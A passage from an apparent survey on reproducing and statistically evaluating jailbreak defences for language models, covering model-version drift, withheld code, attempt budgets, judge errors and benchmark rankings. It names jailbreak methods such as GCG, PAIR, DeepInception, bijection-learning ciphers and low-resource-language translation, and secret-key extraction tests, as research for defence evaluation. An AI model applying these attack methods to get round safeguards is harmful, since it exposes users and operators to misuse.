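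Evertz and colleagues also measured how much the missing details matter. They gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 types of attack. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and a later one in 16.1%. A reader could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of a defence. The differences were much smaller for GPT-4o, where all three snapshots revealed the key in about 1% of attempts or fewer.

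For open models, the name and quantisation level may not be enough to identify the model tested. Evertz and colleagues tested CodeLlama-7B as distributed by two suppliers. Without quantisation, the two versions had similar ASRs of 18% and 19%. With weights rounded to 4 bits, one supplier's version had an ASR of 15% and the other's 58%. Readers of a paper that specified only "CodeLlama-7B, 4-bit" could not tell which version had been defended.

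The problem also affects defences that use a hosted model as a filter. Evertz and colleagues re-implemented a published detector of hateful posts. The original paper identified the model only as GPT-4, so they tried three versions that OpenAI still offered. The detector caught 82% of hateful posts with one version, 62% with another and 41% with the third. Someone who reran the detector with the third version might conclude that the original claim was false, even though the difference came from the model version.

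Reruns of studies that depend on hosted models have gone badly in the neighbouring field of software engineering. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Fucci, 2025) covers 85 articles from two of the field's 2024 conferences. Eighteen of the articles used OpenAI models and supplied research artifacts, but only five had artifacts complete enough to run. None of the five fully reproduced, and three did not seem to reproduce at all. With so few cases, and other possible causes of failure, the study cannot show how much changes in the models contributed.

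### What outsiders cannot rerun

More careful reporting or more work could reduce the difficulties described so far. But outsiders could not repeat some experiments even with unlimited time and money.

Researchers can often use a commercial filter only as part of a hosted service. They can send prompts to the service and record the responses, but they may be unable to switch the filter off or attach it to another model. In that case, they have no undefended model for comparison. The company can also update the filter between tests.

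Once a provider stops offering a snapshot, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment that used it, however precisely the paper identified it. A precise name still helps, because later researchers can see from it that their own version is different. Evertz and colleagues give a good example of disclosure. When Microsoft substantially updated its open model Phi-3-mini under the same name, it published results for both versions and recorded which revision of the files contained the change. Earlier revisions of open models usually remain available, so researchers can go back to the one they need.

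Unreleased weights cause a similar problem for defences that include a trained component. Other researchers can train a replacement, as happened with the missing SafeDecoding adapters, but they cannot repeat the original training if the data are also secret. They also cannot check whether the developers trained on requests that later appeared in the test, which would make the defence look more effective than it would be on new requests.

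### Why authors withhold code

Authors most readily cite the risk of misuse as their reason for withholding code. This reason is stronger for attack code, which someone could turn against a real service, than for defences. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 54 papers that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Authors released the code for 39% of the papers. For another 11%, they withheld the full code but printed the offensive prompts. Only 7% of the papers gave security as a reason for withholding the code or restricting access to it, and 43% did not mention availability.

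Even in a field with a serious risk of misuse, authors seldom gave that risk as their reason for withholding code. Much more often they gave no reason, so readers cannot tell whether they were being cautious, lacked time or had some other motive. This may change, because the 2026 rules of all six security conferences that Happe and Cito compared allow organisers to reject papers over ethics. One of the six, USENIX Security, requires authors to list either what they did to reduce harm or the risks that remain.

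Fang and colleagues' results weaken the case for withholding attack code. Their agents took 28 minutes on average to rebuild an attack, and the eight attacks they rebuilt from papers alone had success rates between 75% and 96%. Once a paper fully describes a simple attack, keeping the code private may delay a capable attacker very little. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system adds to the risk by making known attacks easier to run at scale.

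Releasing a defence's code lets attackers test prompts against a private copy as often as they like, without the operator noticing. But independent evaluators need similar access to design an adaptive attack. If a defence works only while its design is secret, its developers should say so in the threat model, since the protection may disappear once somebody leaks or guesses the design.

Companies also have a commercial interest in secrecy. A competitor with a filter's weights could use the filter without paying or learn how to build a similar one. Happe and Cito did not record commercial motives, so their figures cannot show how often these contribute to secrecy.

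Authors can also release only part of their work. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a study of defences for applications built on language models, comes with its attack prompts and the four artificial applications used to test them, but not the engine that runs the tests. Its authors argue that releasing the prompts benefits defenders enough to outweigh the small advantage to attackers, but they give no reason for withholding the engine. Other researchers can reuse the prompts and applications, but they have to write the connecting code themselves, with the risks of reimplementation described above.

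### Alternatives to full release

Under controlled access, a developer lets approved researchers run a defence without releasing its code. This could answer both the misuse and the commercial objections, and would let outsiders try new attacks. For a fair comparison, the researchers would also need to run the model without the defence and know that the version will not change during the test. The developer would still decide who gets access and for how long, so critics might find it harder than partners to repeat a test.

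Developers can instead publish their prompts and the model's responses. Chao and colleagues archive this material in *JailbreakBench* so that later work has a stable basis for comparison. Anyone can rescore the saved responses with a different judge, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. But saved responses cannot show how a defence would perform against a new attack or on another model.

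Releasing responses has its own risks. Chu and colleagues found 1,803 responses in the *JailbreakBench* archive, 940 of them labelled as successful jailbreaks. The responses included phishing instructions and defamatory articles, stored as plain text with no warning or access restrictions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) defends the release, arguing that the code for most jailbreak attacks is already public, so the archive gives malicious users nothing new. The *JailbreakBench* team also shared the material with leading AI companies before publication.

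This is a reasonable defence of publishing the archive, but not of publishing it without warnings. Chu and colleagues recommend prominent warnings and guidelines for responsible use, which researchers could add with almost no effort. Restricting access to the most harmful responses would be a stronger safeguard and would still let other groups check the scores.

Artifact evaluation checks the code that authors do submit. Volunteers appointed by a conference test whether it works and award the paper a badge if it passes. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that the process is optional and that the "functional" and "reusable" badges certify only that the code is documented, complete and able to run. ACM has separate badges for confirming a paper's numbers. A functional badge is still useful to someone who needs to run a rival defence,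 because it makes a failed installation less likely.

Evidence is mixed on whether artifact evaluation improves reproducibility. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* cites a study of machine-learning papers at four leading security conferences over a decade. Artifacts accompanied 40% of the papers, and 44% of those artifacts ran, so about 18% of the papers had working code. Introducing evaluation committees brought no statistically significant improvement in availability or in how often the code worked. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), by contrast, cites research on leading security conferences as showing that evaluation makes successful reproduction more likely.

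Both findings could be true. Code that has passed an evaluation may run more often than other code, while the overall share of papers with working code stays the same because evaluation is voluntary and careful authors are the most likely to take part. If so, a badge is a useful sign that a defence's code will run, but offering badges does little to make other authors release their code.

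## Experiments that change the settings, the number of attempts or the judge

Researchers who have working code still have to choose the other settings, the number of attempts and the judge. Several groups have varied these choices to see how much the attack success rate (ASR) changes. Most of their experiments compare attacks or models rather than defences, but researchers measure a defence's ASR the same way, so these choices can change it too.

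### Small changes in the settings

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG attack against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with six slightly different set-ups, all of which a careful researcher might have tried. They used the first 100 requests from HarmBench, a common collection of harmful requests, and counted a request as a success if any prompt from the attack's 250 steps worked.

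| Change from the reference set-up | ASR |
|---|---|
| None (Meta's chat template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights) | 77% |
| Hugging Face's chat template | 85% |
| Token filter from a widely used GCG implementation | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

With a system prompt, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Without one, it was only 47%.

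In Beyer and colleagues' experiments, 8-bit quantisation lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 6 points compared with the reference set-up. They report an effect of 14 points, but that figure compares the 8-bit model with the highest result, which used a different chat template.

A second experiment measured the effect of allowing for the whitespace token that Llama-2-7B puts at the start of each response. GCG reached an ASR of 91% when the attack code allowed for this token and 63% when it did not. Like some of the toolkit faults described earlier, this omission is hard to spot, because the token disappears when software converts the output to text.

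Some settings can favour one defence over another. Many automated attacks try to make the model begin its response with a fixed phrase. If a defence makes that phrase unlikely but does little to stop harmful responses that begin differently, these attacks will make it look stronger than it is. Beyer and colleagues found that several models with extra safety training gave the standard phrase an unusually low probability, even in reply to a harmless request. They suspect that the models' training data contained similar phrases.

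### How many requests a comparison needs

Even with identical settings, chance affects the result, because the requests in a test are only a sample of those an attacker might make. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, 75 of 150 requests succeed, which gives an observed ASR of 50% with a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. The real uncertainty is larger, because sampled responses add noise and real requests may differ from those in the test. Common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 requests, and some papers use as few as 40 of them.

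Many defences have an ASR close to zero, where the textbook interval (the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors) works badly. For 0 successes in 100 requests, it has no width at all. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, uses the Wilson interval for this reason:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

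Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of requests and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 0 successes in 100 requests, the upper limit is 3.7%.

Suppose that attacks succeed on 5 of 100 requests against one defence and on 10 of 100 against another. The second defence looks twice as bad, but the Wilson intervals are roughly 2% to 11% and 6% to 17%. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two defences are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. The usual unpaired test divides the difference by its standard error, using the combined rate of 7.5%:

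$$z=\frac{0.10-0.05}{\sqrt{2\times 0.075\times 0.925/100}}\approx 1.34$$

If the defences were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 18% of the time. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the difference is not statistically significant.

The number of requests needed depends on the power of the test, which is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. If the true rates are $p_1=0.05$ and $p_2=0.10$, the number of requests for each defence is approximately

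$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.1375}{0.0025}\approx 430.$$

A test with 430 requests would be more than four times the size of *JailbreakBench*. It would also take a lot of compute, because GCG with its default settings runs the model about 256,000 times for each request, or about 110 million times per defence.

Detecting large differences takes far fewer requests. In *JailbreakBench*, the perplexity filter had an ASR of 3% under GCG and Erase-and-Check had 17%, and 100 requests are enough to separate the two. Beyer and colleagues accept that small datasets let researchers try ideas quickly and can reveal large effects, and that machine learning has kept advancing despite poor metrics. But many defence papers claim an advantage of only a few percentage points, which a small dataset cannot support.

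The settings experiments have the same limitation. The falls from 91% to 63% and from 77% to 47% are much too large to be chance. The difference between 71% and 85% is less certain. An unpaired test of those two results gives a p-value of about 0.017, but they are the lowest and highest of five results, and multiplying by ten, the number of possible pairs, raises it to 0.17.

A paper that makes many comparisons can find significant differences by chance if it does not correct for the number of tests. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models with 250 trials each and finds a significant difference in 14 of the 21 pairs, without this correction. If all seven models were equally robust, about one pair would still differ significantly by chance. Most of the 14 differences are therefore probably real, but a reader cannot tell which are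 not.

Over-refusal tests can be too small as well. Guan and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's o1 resisted more jailbreaks than existing models and refused fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues estimated from a published chart that o1 answered 232 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222. That difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.12), so the public data alone did not establish that o1 improved on both measures, although larger internal tests supported the claim. Collecting more data would take little compute, since an over-refusal test requires only one response per prompt and no attack.

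### Pairing results by request

Two defences are usually tested on the same requests, some of which are harder to defend against than others. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the defences request by request. McNemar's test uses only the requests on which exactly one defence failed, and checks whether those failures are split between the two defences more unevenly than chance would explain. *PACE* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents that use tools, specifies this test for identical cases and settings, together with Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. It does not claim that any of its differences are statistically significant.

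In the example of 5 and 10 successful attacks, the result depends on how many requests the two sets of failures have in common. The last column gives the approximate number of requests a larger test would need for 80% power if the same pattern held.

| Failures in common | Only the first defence failed | Only the second failed | p-value with 100 requests | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.06 | 155 |
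| 3 | 2 | 7 | 0.18 | 280 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0.30 | 470 |

Pairing can cut the number of requests needed by almost two-thirds if the defences tend to fail on the same requests, but it doesn't reduce the number if their failures are unrelated. Even with complete overlap, 100 requests are not quite enough to distinguish a defence that fails 5 times from one that fails 10 times.

A paired test needs the outcome for each request, which readers can't get from a table of percentages. Authors who run the rival defences themselves have these outcomes and could publish them. *Breaking the Assumptions* treats its prompts as independent and uses unpaired tests, which are simpler but may miss real differences.

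Repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent evidence. *The Great Pretender* (2026) tests 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and calculates its intervals from all 5,000 results. If runs of the same prompt tend to agree, those intervals are too narrow. If the correlation between those runs were 0.5, the 5,000 results would carry about as much information as 1,670 independent ones.

*Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unneeded access AI agents still have under each defence, avoids this mistake by resampling whole tasks instead of individual tests. With 97 tasks, its intervals clearly separate the defences from simple reference policies but seldom from one another. The intervals all overlap for the four defences tested with both models that made the access decisions.

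### The number of attempts

A short calculation shows how much a larger attempt budget can raise the ASR. Suppose that each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, so all $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of a single attempt that succeeds with probability $p=0.01$. At least one success occurs about 60% of the time with 90 attempts and about 98% of the time with 400, although the protection against a single attempt is unchanged.

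Real requests differ in difficulty, so researchers cannot simply put an average success rate into the formula. Suppose that every request has a 1% chance of getting past defence A on each attempt, while 5% of requests always get past defence B and the rest never do. With one attempt, A looks better because its ASR is 1% and B's is 5%. With 90 attempts, A's ASR rises to 60% and B's stays at 5%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for such differences with a Beta–Binomial model, in which the chance of success varies from request to request.

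Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. The attacks could draw very different numbers of responses per request. DeepInception, which uses a fictional story, got one, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request could get up to 25.

On Vicuna, rewriting had an ASR of 64% and DeepInception had 32%. When Nguyen and colleagues then allowed each attack at most five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%, which reversed their ranking.

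The number of responses was only part of the reason for the reversal. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, which gave it fewer starting points. It makes extra model calls to rewrite prompts and check for refusals, so five responses take more calls with rewriting than with DeepInception.

DeepInception's results also show the formula's limits. If every request had a 32% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would give an ASR of about 85%. The observed ASR was 66%, which suggests that some requests were much harder than others.

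Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that any of their differences are statistically significant. An unpaired test would show that both leads are too large to be easily explained by chance in the choice of requests. But they ran the full experiment only once, and a second run of the same attacks might have given different rates.

In another experiment, they sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack. With one response per request, the ASR was 0% under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, the ASR was 50% under one judge and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. A test of a defence against an attack with 100 attempts should therefore also send the plain requests 100 times. Otherwise, it may credit the attack with successes that came from repetition.

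Many papers avoid this randomness by always taking the model's most probable next token. This makes a test easier to repeat, but deployed chatbots usually sample their responses. As Beyer and colleagues point out, a model that refuses under the deterministic setting may still give harmful responses fairly often in normal use.

A fair budget also depends on the threat model. Beyer and colleagues distinguish attacks that test many prompts on the model from those that prepare one prompt and test only that. An operator might block an account that sends hundreds of similar prompts, and a result based on hundreds of attempts would then exaggerate the danger. An attacker with many accounts could be harder to stop.

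More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 50 attempts will produce at least one false success on 39.5% of requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which this may have changed a ranking. Best-of-N, an attack that can draw up to 10,000 responses per request, had the highest ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest once the results were adjusted for the judge's false alarms.

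### Reporting more than one configuration

An attack can have dozens of possible configurations, and papers often report only the best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers report the best and the mean ASR along with two new measures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the best result is from the average:

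$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}.$$

Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeds. Maple and colleagues calculated it on 100 HarmBench requests for PAIR and for bijection learning, an attack based on an invented cipher.

| Attack and model | Configurations | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
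| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Different versions of bijection learning worked on different requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best version succeeded on 17% of requests, but 43% were vulnerable to at least one version. A defence tested only against the best version could therefore leave many requests exposed. These models had no added defence, but researchers could calculate the same figures with one in place.

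Both measures depend on which configurations researchers include. On Mistral, six of the 36 versions of bijection learning had a mean ASR of 66%, while the other 30 seldom worked. The VSM for those six alone would be 0.19 instead of 0.80. Those six are the only ones in which the cipher leaves every letter unchanged, so the best result provides little evidence of how well the cipher works.

Measuring union coverage over 36 configurations also gives an attacker 36 attempts at each request. Some of the increase in coverage comes from the extra attempts, and some may come from the judge's errors. If the judge has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, 36 attempts would produce a false success on about 30% of requests. Comparing the union coverage of two defences is therefore fair only if both face the same configurations and the judge rarely produces false positives.

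### What happens when the judge changes

Nguyen and colleagues scored their eight attacks with three judges. The first counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. The second is a trained classifier. The third is the language model Qwen3-30B, which applies the written criteria of StrongREJECT, a benchmark that rates how specific and convincing a response is. The table gives the average ASR over the three models.

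| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context attack | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The low-resource language attack, which translates requests into languages such as Zulu, ranked first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the attack's final responses on Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those 31 contained no refusal phrase but did not help the attacker.

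Neither of the two model-based judges was always stricter. The classifier marked DeepInception as successful on none of the requests, while Qwen3-30B marked it as successful on 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues did not validate Qwen3-30B against independent human labels, and two of the attacks used the same model when building their prompts. Its scores are therefore not a reliable standard for the other judges, although the manual review supports the low figure for translation.

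Counting an attack as successful whenever the response contains no listed refusal phrase can distort a comparison between defences. A filter usually returns a fixed refusal, which should match any such list. A defence that alters the prompt may make the model produce confused text, which contains no refusal phrase and so counts as a successful attack. This method would then favour the filter, even if neither defence let anything harmful through.

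A different judge can also change whether a result is statistically significant. In the comparison of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses to 313 harmful requests as safe, and 78.9% of Claude's. Beyer and colleagues calculated a p-value of 0.004 for this difference. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, which gives a p-value of 0.38. The automated judge had underrated the safety of both models, and had underrated Claude's by more than twice as much as o1's.

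### Comparing judges with people

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation data, each labelled by three people. A judge's precision is the share of its flagged responses that are harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful responses that it flags. The last column below follows from Gao's figures, which imply that the human majority considered about 270 of the responses (45%) harmful.

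| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The classifier missed very few harmful responses but wrongly flagged a fair number of harmless ones. The other three judges, general language models with grading instructions, missed between about a third and 94% of the harmful responses. The same responses would have produced an ASR anywhere from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge.

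Gao's results are not enough evidence to reject language models as judges. Gao tested small models and did not tune their instructions, while Llama-3-70B with a custom prompt agreed with the human majority on 91% of cases in *JailbreakBench*. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's creators built the dataset Gao used to validate that classifier.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports worse results for judges. People labelled 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with it on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses.) Four other judges scored a balanced subset and did little better than chance. Their accuracy varied with the model under attack. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% from a larger Gemma model.

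These figures apply to hard cases, because the sample contained only responses that one judge had already flagged. It left out the obvious refusals that make up most of a normal test, so accuracy over a whole test would be higher. The result is still a serious warning about attacks with many attempts, which search through large numbers of responses for one that a judge will flag. The study did not include defences, which may make judging even harder, according to its limitations section.

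Judges can agree with each other and still be inaccurate. For several types of request in this study, the judges were almost unanimous but disagreed with the human labels, so adding judges with the same weakness would not have helped.

Criteria written for each question may help more. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, surveyed 37 jailbreak studies and found that most judged responses by keywords or with a general language model that had no criteria for each request. They assembled 200 harmful questions and wrote a checklist for each, with an average of 4.3 items that a useful answer would have to contain. The score is the share of these items that the judge finds in the response.

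Ten attacks scored much lower on this test than in earlier papers. The best averaged about 30%, whereas those papers had reported success rates above 90% for some of the attacks. The two figures measure different things, because a response that covers half of the checklist scores 50% on this test, but a yes-or-no judge would count it as a full success or a failure. The questions and models also differed, so the drop does not show how much earlier judges inflated success rates.

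A more direct comparison used responses that had failed in recognisable ways, such as only rewording the request. The HarmBench classifier counted 64% of these failed responses as successes, a rule based on refusal phrases counted 88%, and the checklist judge counted 5%. These error rates are approximate because a language model had picked out the failed responses, and a few did contain some harmful information.

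Checklists also made the result depend less on which language model did the scoring. Huang and colleagues report that the variance between scoring models fell by at least 76%. Part of this reduction may come from the scoring scale, because an average of several small checks varies less than one all-or-nothing verdict. Low variance does not guarantee accuracy, but on 700 responses their main judge agreed with two human experts 97% and 95% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time.

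### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know a judge's precision and recall, they can estimate the true ASR. Responses that are both harmful and flagged make up a share of all responses equal to the observed ASR times the precision. The same share also equals the true ASR times the recall. Setting the two equal gives

$$\text{true ASR}=\text{observed ASR}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

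If the HarmBench classifier gives an ASR of 40%, and its precision and recall are the same as in Gao's test, the true ASR is 0.40 × 0.835 / 0.974, or about 34%.

Gao recommends multiplying the share of responses flagged by precision alone. This gives 33% in the example, which is close enough because the classifier's recall is nearly perfect. Gao acknowledges that the method fails when recall is low. For example, Qwen2.5-7B flagged 8.4% of the 596 responses. Multiplying by precision reduces that to 7.9%, while the full formula raises it to the correct 45%.

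When an experiment allows several attempts per request, researchers need the precision and recall of the judge's final verdict on each request. A judge that is accurate on single responses may be much less accurate on whole requests, because one false alarm among 50 responses is enough to count the request as a success.

A judge's precision depends on how common harmful responses are, so a value measured on the undefended model can't be used for every defence. When a defence stops most attacks, few harmful responses remain, but the judge still wrongly flags some of the many harmless ones, so its precision falls. The table below assumes that the judge keeps the recall of 0.974 and the false positive rate of about 16% implied by Gao's results for the HarmBench classifier.

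| | Undefended model | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True ASR | 45% | 4% | 2% |
| Observed ASR | 53% | 19% | 18% |
| Judge's actual precision | 84% | 20% | 11% |
| ASR corrected with the undefended model's precision | 45% | 16% | 15% |

The correction works perfectly for the undefended model but badly for both defences. It also hides that defence B lets through half as many attacks as defence A.

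A better method uses the false positive rate, which does not depend on how common harmful responses are. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for language-model judges:

$$\text{true ASR}=\frac{\text{observed ASR}-\text{false positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false positive rate}}.$$

For defence B, this gives (0.176 − 0.160) / (0.974 − 0.160), or about 2%, as it should. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval to the correction and provides code for both.

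The interval matters because the estimate can be very imprecise. With 100 requests, sampling error alone gives defence B's corrected ASR a margin of about ±9 points, and the formula can return a negative rate. The correction cannot make up for a judge that raises false alarms far more often than the defence fails.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on every defence's responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can bias a comparison if the judge's accuracy differs between them. Its accuracy is likely to differ between defences. For example, a judge will hardly ever flag a filter's fixed refusal, so subtracting a 16% false positive rate would make the filter look better than it is. Each defence needs error rates measured on its own responses.

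For a strong defence, the simplest solution is to have people read the responses. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 by hand for each new method. In the example above, reading defence B's 18 flagged responses would remove nearly all the false alarms, and reading the other 82 would reveal any harmful ones the judge missed. Readers also disagree, as Huang and colleagues' two experts did on 7% of cases, so a gap of one or two points between strong defences may depend on how people interpret a few borderline responses.

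## Benchmarks that run many defences under the same conditions

A benchmark that runs every defence in one harness can use the same model, requests, attacks and judge throughout, which makes differences in score easier to attribute to the defences themselves. Its developers still have to choose each defence's settings, supply any helper model it needs, decide whether attacks may adapt to the defence, and combine the results of many attacks into one ranking. These choices can lead two careful benchmarks to rank the same defences differently.

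### JailbreakBench and its leaderboard

JailbreakBench is the oldest of the five benchmarks discussed here. Chao and colleagues fixed the requests, the judge and the system prompts, made every model choose its most probable next token, and limited responses to 150 tokens by default. Their archive contains the prompts, the responses, the judge's verdicts, the number of queries and each attack's settings. It lets others test a new defence without running the attacks again.

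Teams that submit an attack send their prompts, preferably for Vicuna and Llama-2 so that others can compare them with earlier attacks. They may use any settings, but the organisers can check entries by hand and flag those with many false positives. Teams that submit a defence contribute its code, so that all users of the benchmark have access to it.

If defences were judged only by attack success rate (ASR), the best one would be a system that refuses everything, since its ASR is 0%. Chao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, and they flag any defence or model that refuses more than 90% of them. A defence that refused 85% would still pass. Llama-2 strongly resisted most attacks, but even without a defence it refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, compared with 9% for Vicuna. Adding defences did not raise either figure substantially.

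The models on the leaderboard described in the 2024 paper are now old, and the newest is a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. The dates beside the entries can also be misleading, because they appear to show when an attack was published, not when it was tested. For example, the entry for GCG against the perplexity filter is dated July 2023, before JailbreakBench existed. Anyone citing a position on the leaderboard should check which model and attacks it refers to, and when the test took place.

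### Four later comparisons

The later benchmarks cover more defences or more models, but seldom both.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Defences compared | Models | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGuard | 19 | 9 | 49 | Language model; only 10 out of 10 counts as a success |
| Guardrail study | 9 | 9, in 13 versions | Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-13B | GPT-4o; only 5 out of 5 counts |
| TeleAI-Safety | 19 | 29 | 14, but only Vicuna-7B with defences | 19 judges for attacks on undefended Vicuna-7B |
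| Security Cube | 13 | 5 | 10 | 4 judges compared |

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, which implements 12 defences, and benchmarked nine of them. They used the 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and Llama-3.1-8B wherever an attack or defence needed a helper model. Defences lowered the ASR by about a third to a half overall. The strongest were paraphrasing, which rewords the user's prompt, and Semantic SmoothLLM, a variant of SmoothLLM that rewords the prompt instead of altering characters. Defences helped most on models that were vulnerable to begin with. Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had ASRs below 3% with no added defence.

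The guardrail study is the survey by Wang and colleagues that the classification of defences by stage comes from. They tested several guardrails in two versions, one that checks the prompt and one that also checks the response. GuardReasoner, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it classifies a text, had the lowest average ASR on both models when it checked prompts, with 13.5% on Llama-3-8B and 15.6% on Vicuna-13B.

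*TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of defences, with 29, including five that change the model's weights. Averaging the published attack success rates (ASRs) over all 19 attacks gives RA-LLM the lowest ASR, 12.7%. RA-LLM removes random parts of a prompt and checks whether the model still answers. ICD, which shows the model examples of refusals, is second with 14.8%.

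*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents Security Cube. According to its artifact record, the paper belongs to the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Xu and colleagues report that rankings based on several measures often contradict conclusions drawn from ASR alone. By their count, only five of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys examined how well a defence preserves a model's usefulness.

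They also measure a defence by its relative reduction in ASR. If $\alpha$ is the ASR of the undefended model and $\alpha_d$ the ASR with the defence, the defence success rate is

$$\nu=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}.$$

A value of 1 means that the defence stopped every attack that succeeded without it, and 0 means that it had no effect. This makes results on weak and strong models easier to compare, but the measure is unstable when $\alpha$ is close to zero, and a system that refuses everything still gets a perfect score.

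### How far the rankings agree

Six defences appear in both TeleAI-Safety and the guardrail study, and two of them are also in JailbreakBench. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta that checks prompts. Gradient Cuff and GradSafe look for signs of an attack in the model's gradients. The table shows the average ASR over each benchmark's attacks, calculated from the published rates. The guardrail study's figures for GuardReasoner cover the version that checks responses, because Chen, Zhao and colleagues class it as an output defence.

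| Defence | JailbreakBench, Vicuna-13B | TeleAI-Safety, Vicuna-7B | Guardrail study, Vicuna-13B | Guardrail study, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 82.0% | 50.7% | 62.3% | 23.7% |
| GuardReasoner | | 16.5% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Prompt Guard | | 21.6% | 34.3% | 16.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 50.0% | 22.7% | 53.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient Cuff | | 26.7% | 41.1% | 14.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 62.5% | 27.5% | 57.0% | 23.9% |
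| GradSafe | | 27.7% | 63.9% | 22.4% |

(Wang and colleagues print an average of 64.9% for undefended Vicuna-13B, but the nine rates in their table average 62.3%.)

Spearman's coefficient measures how well two rankings agree:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

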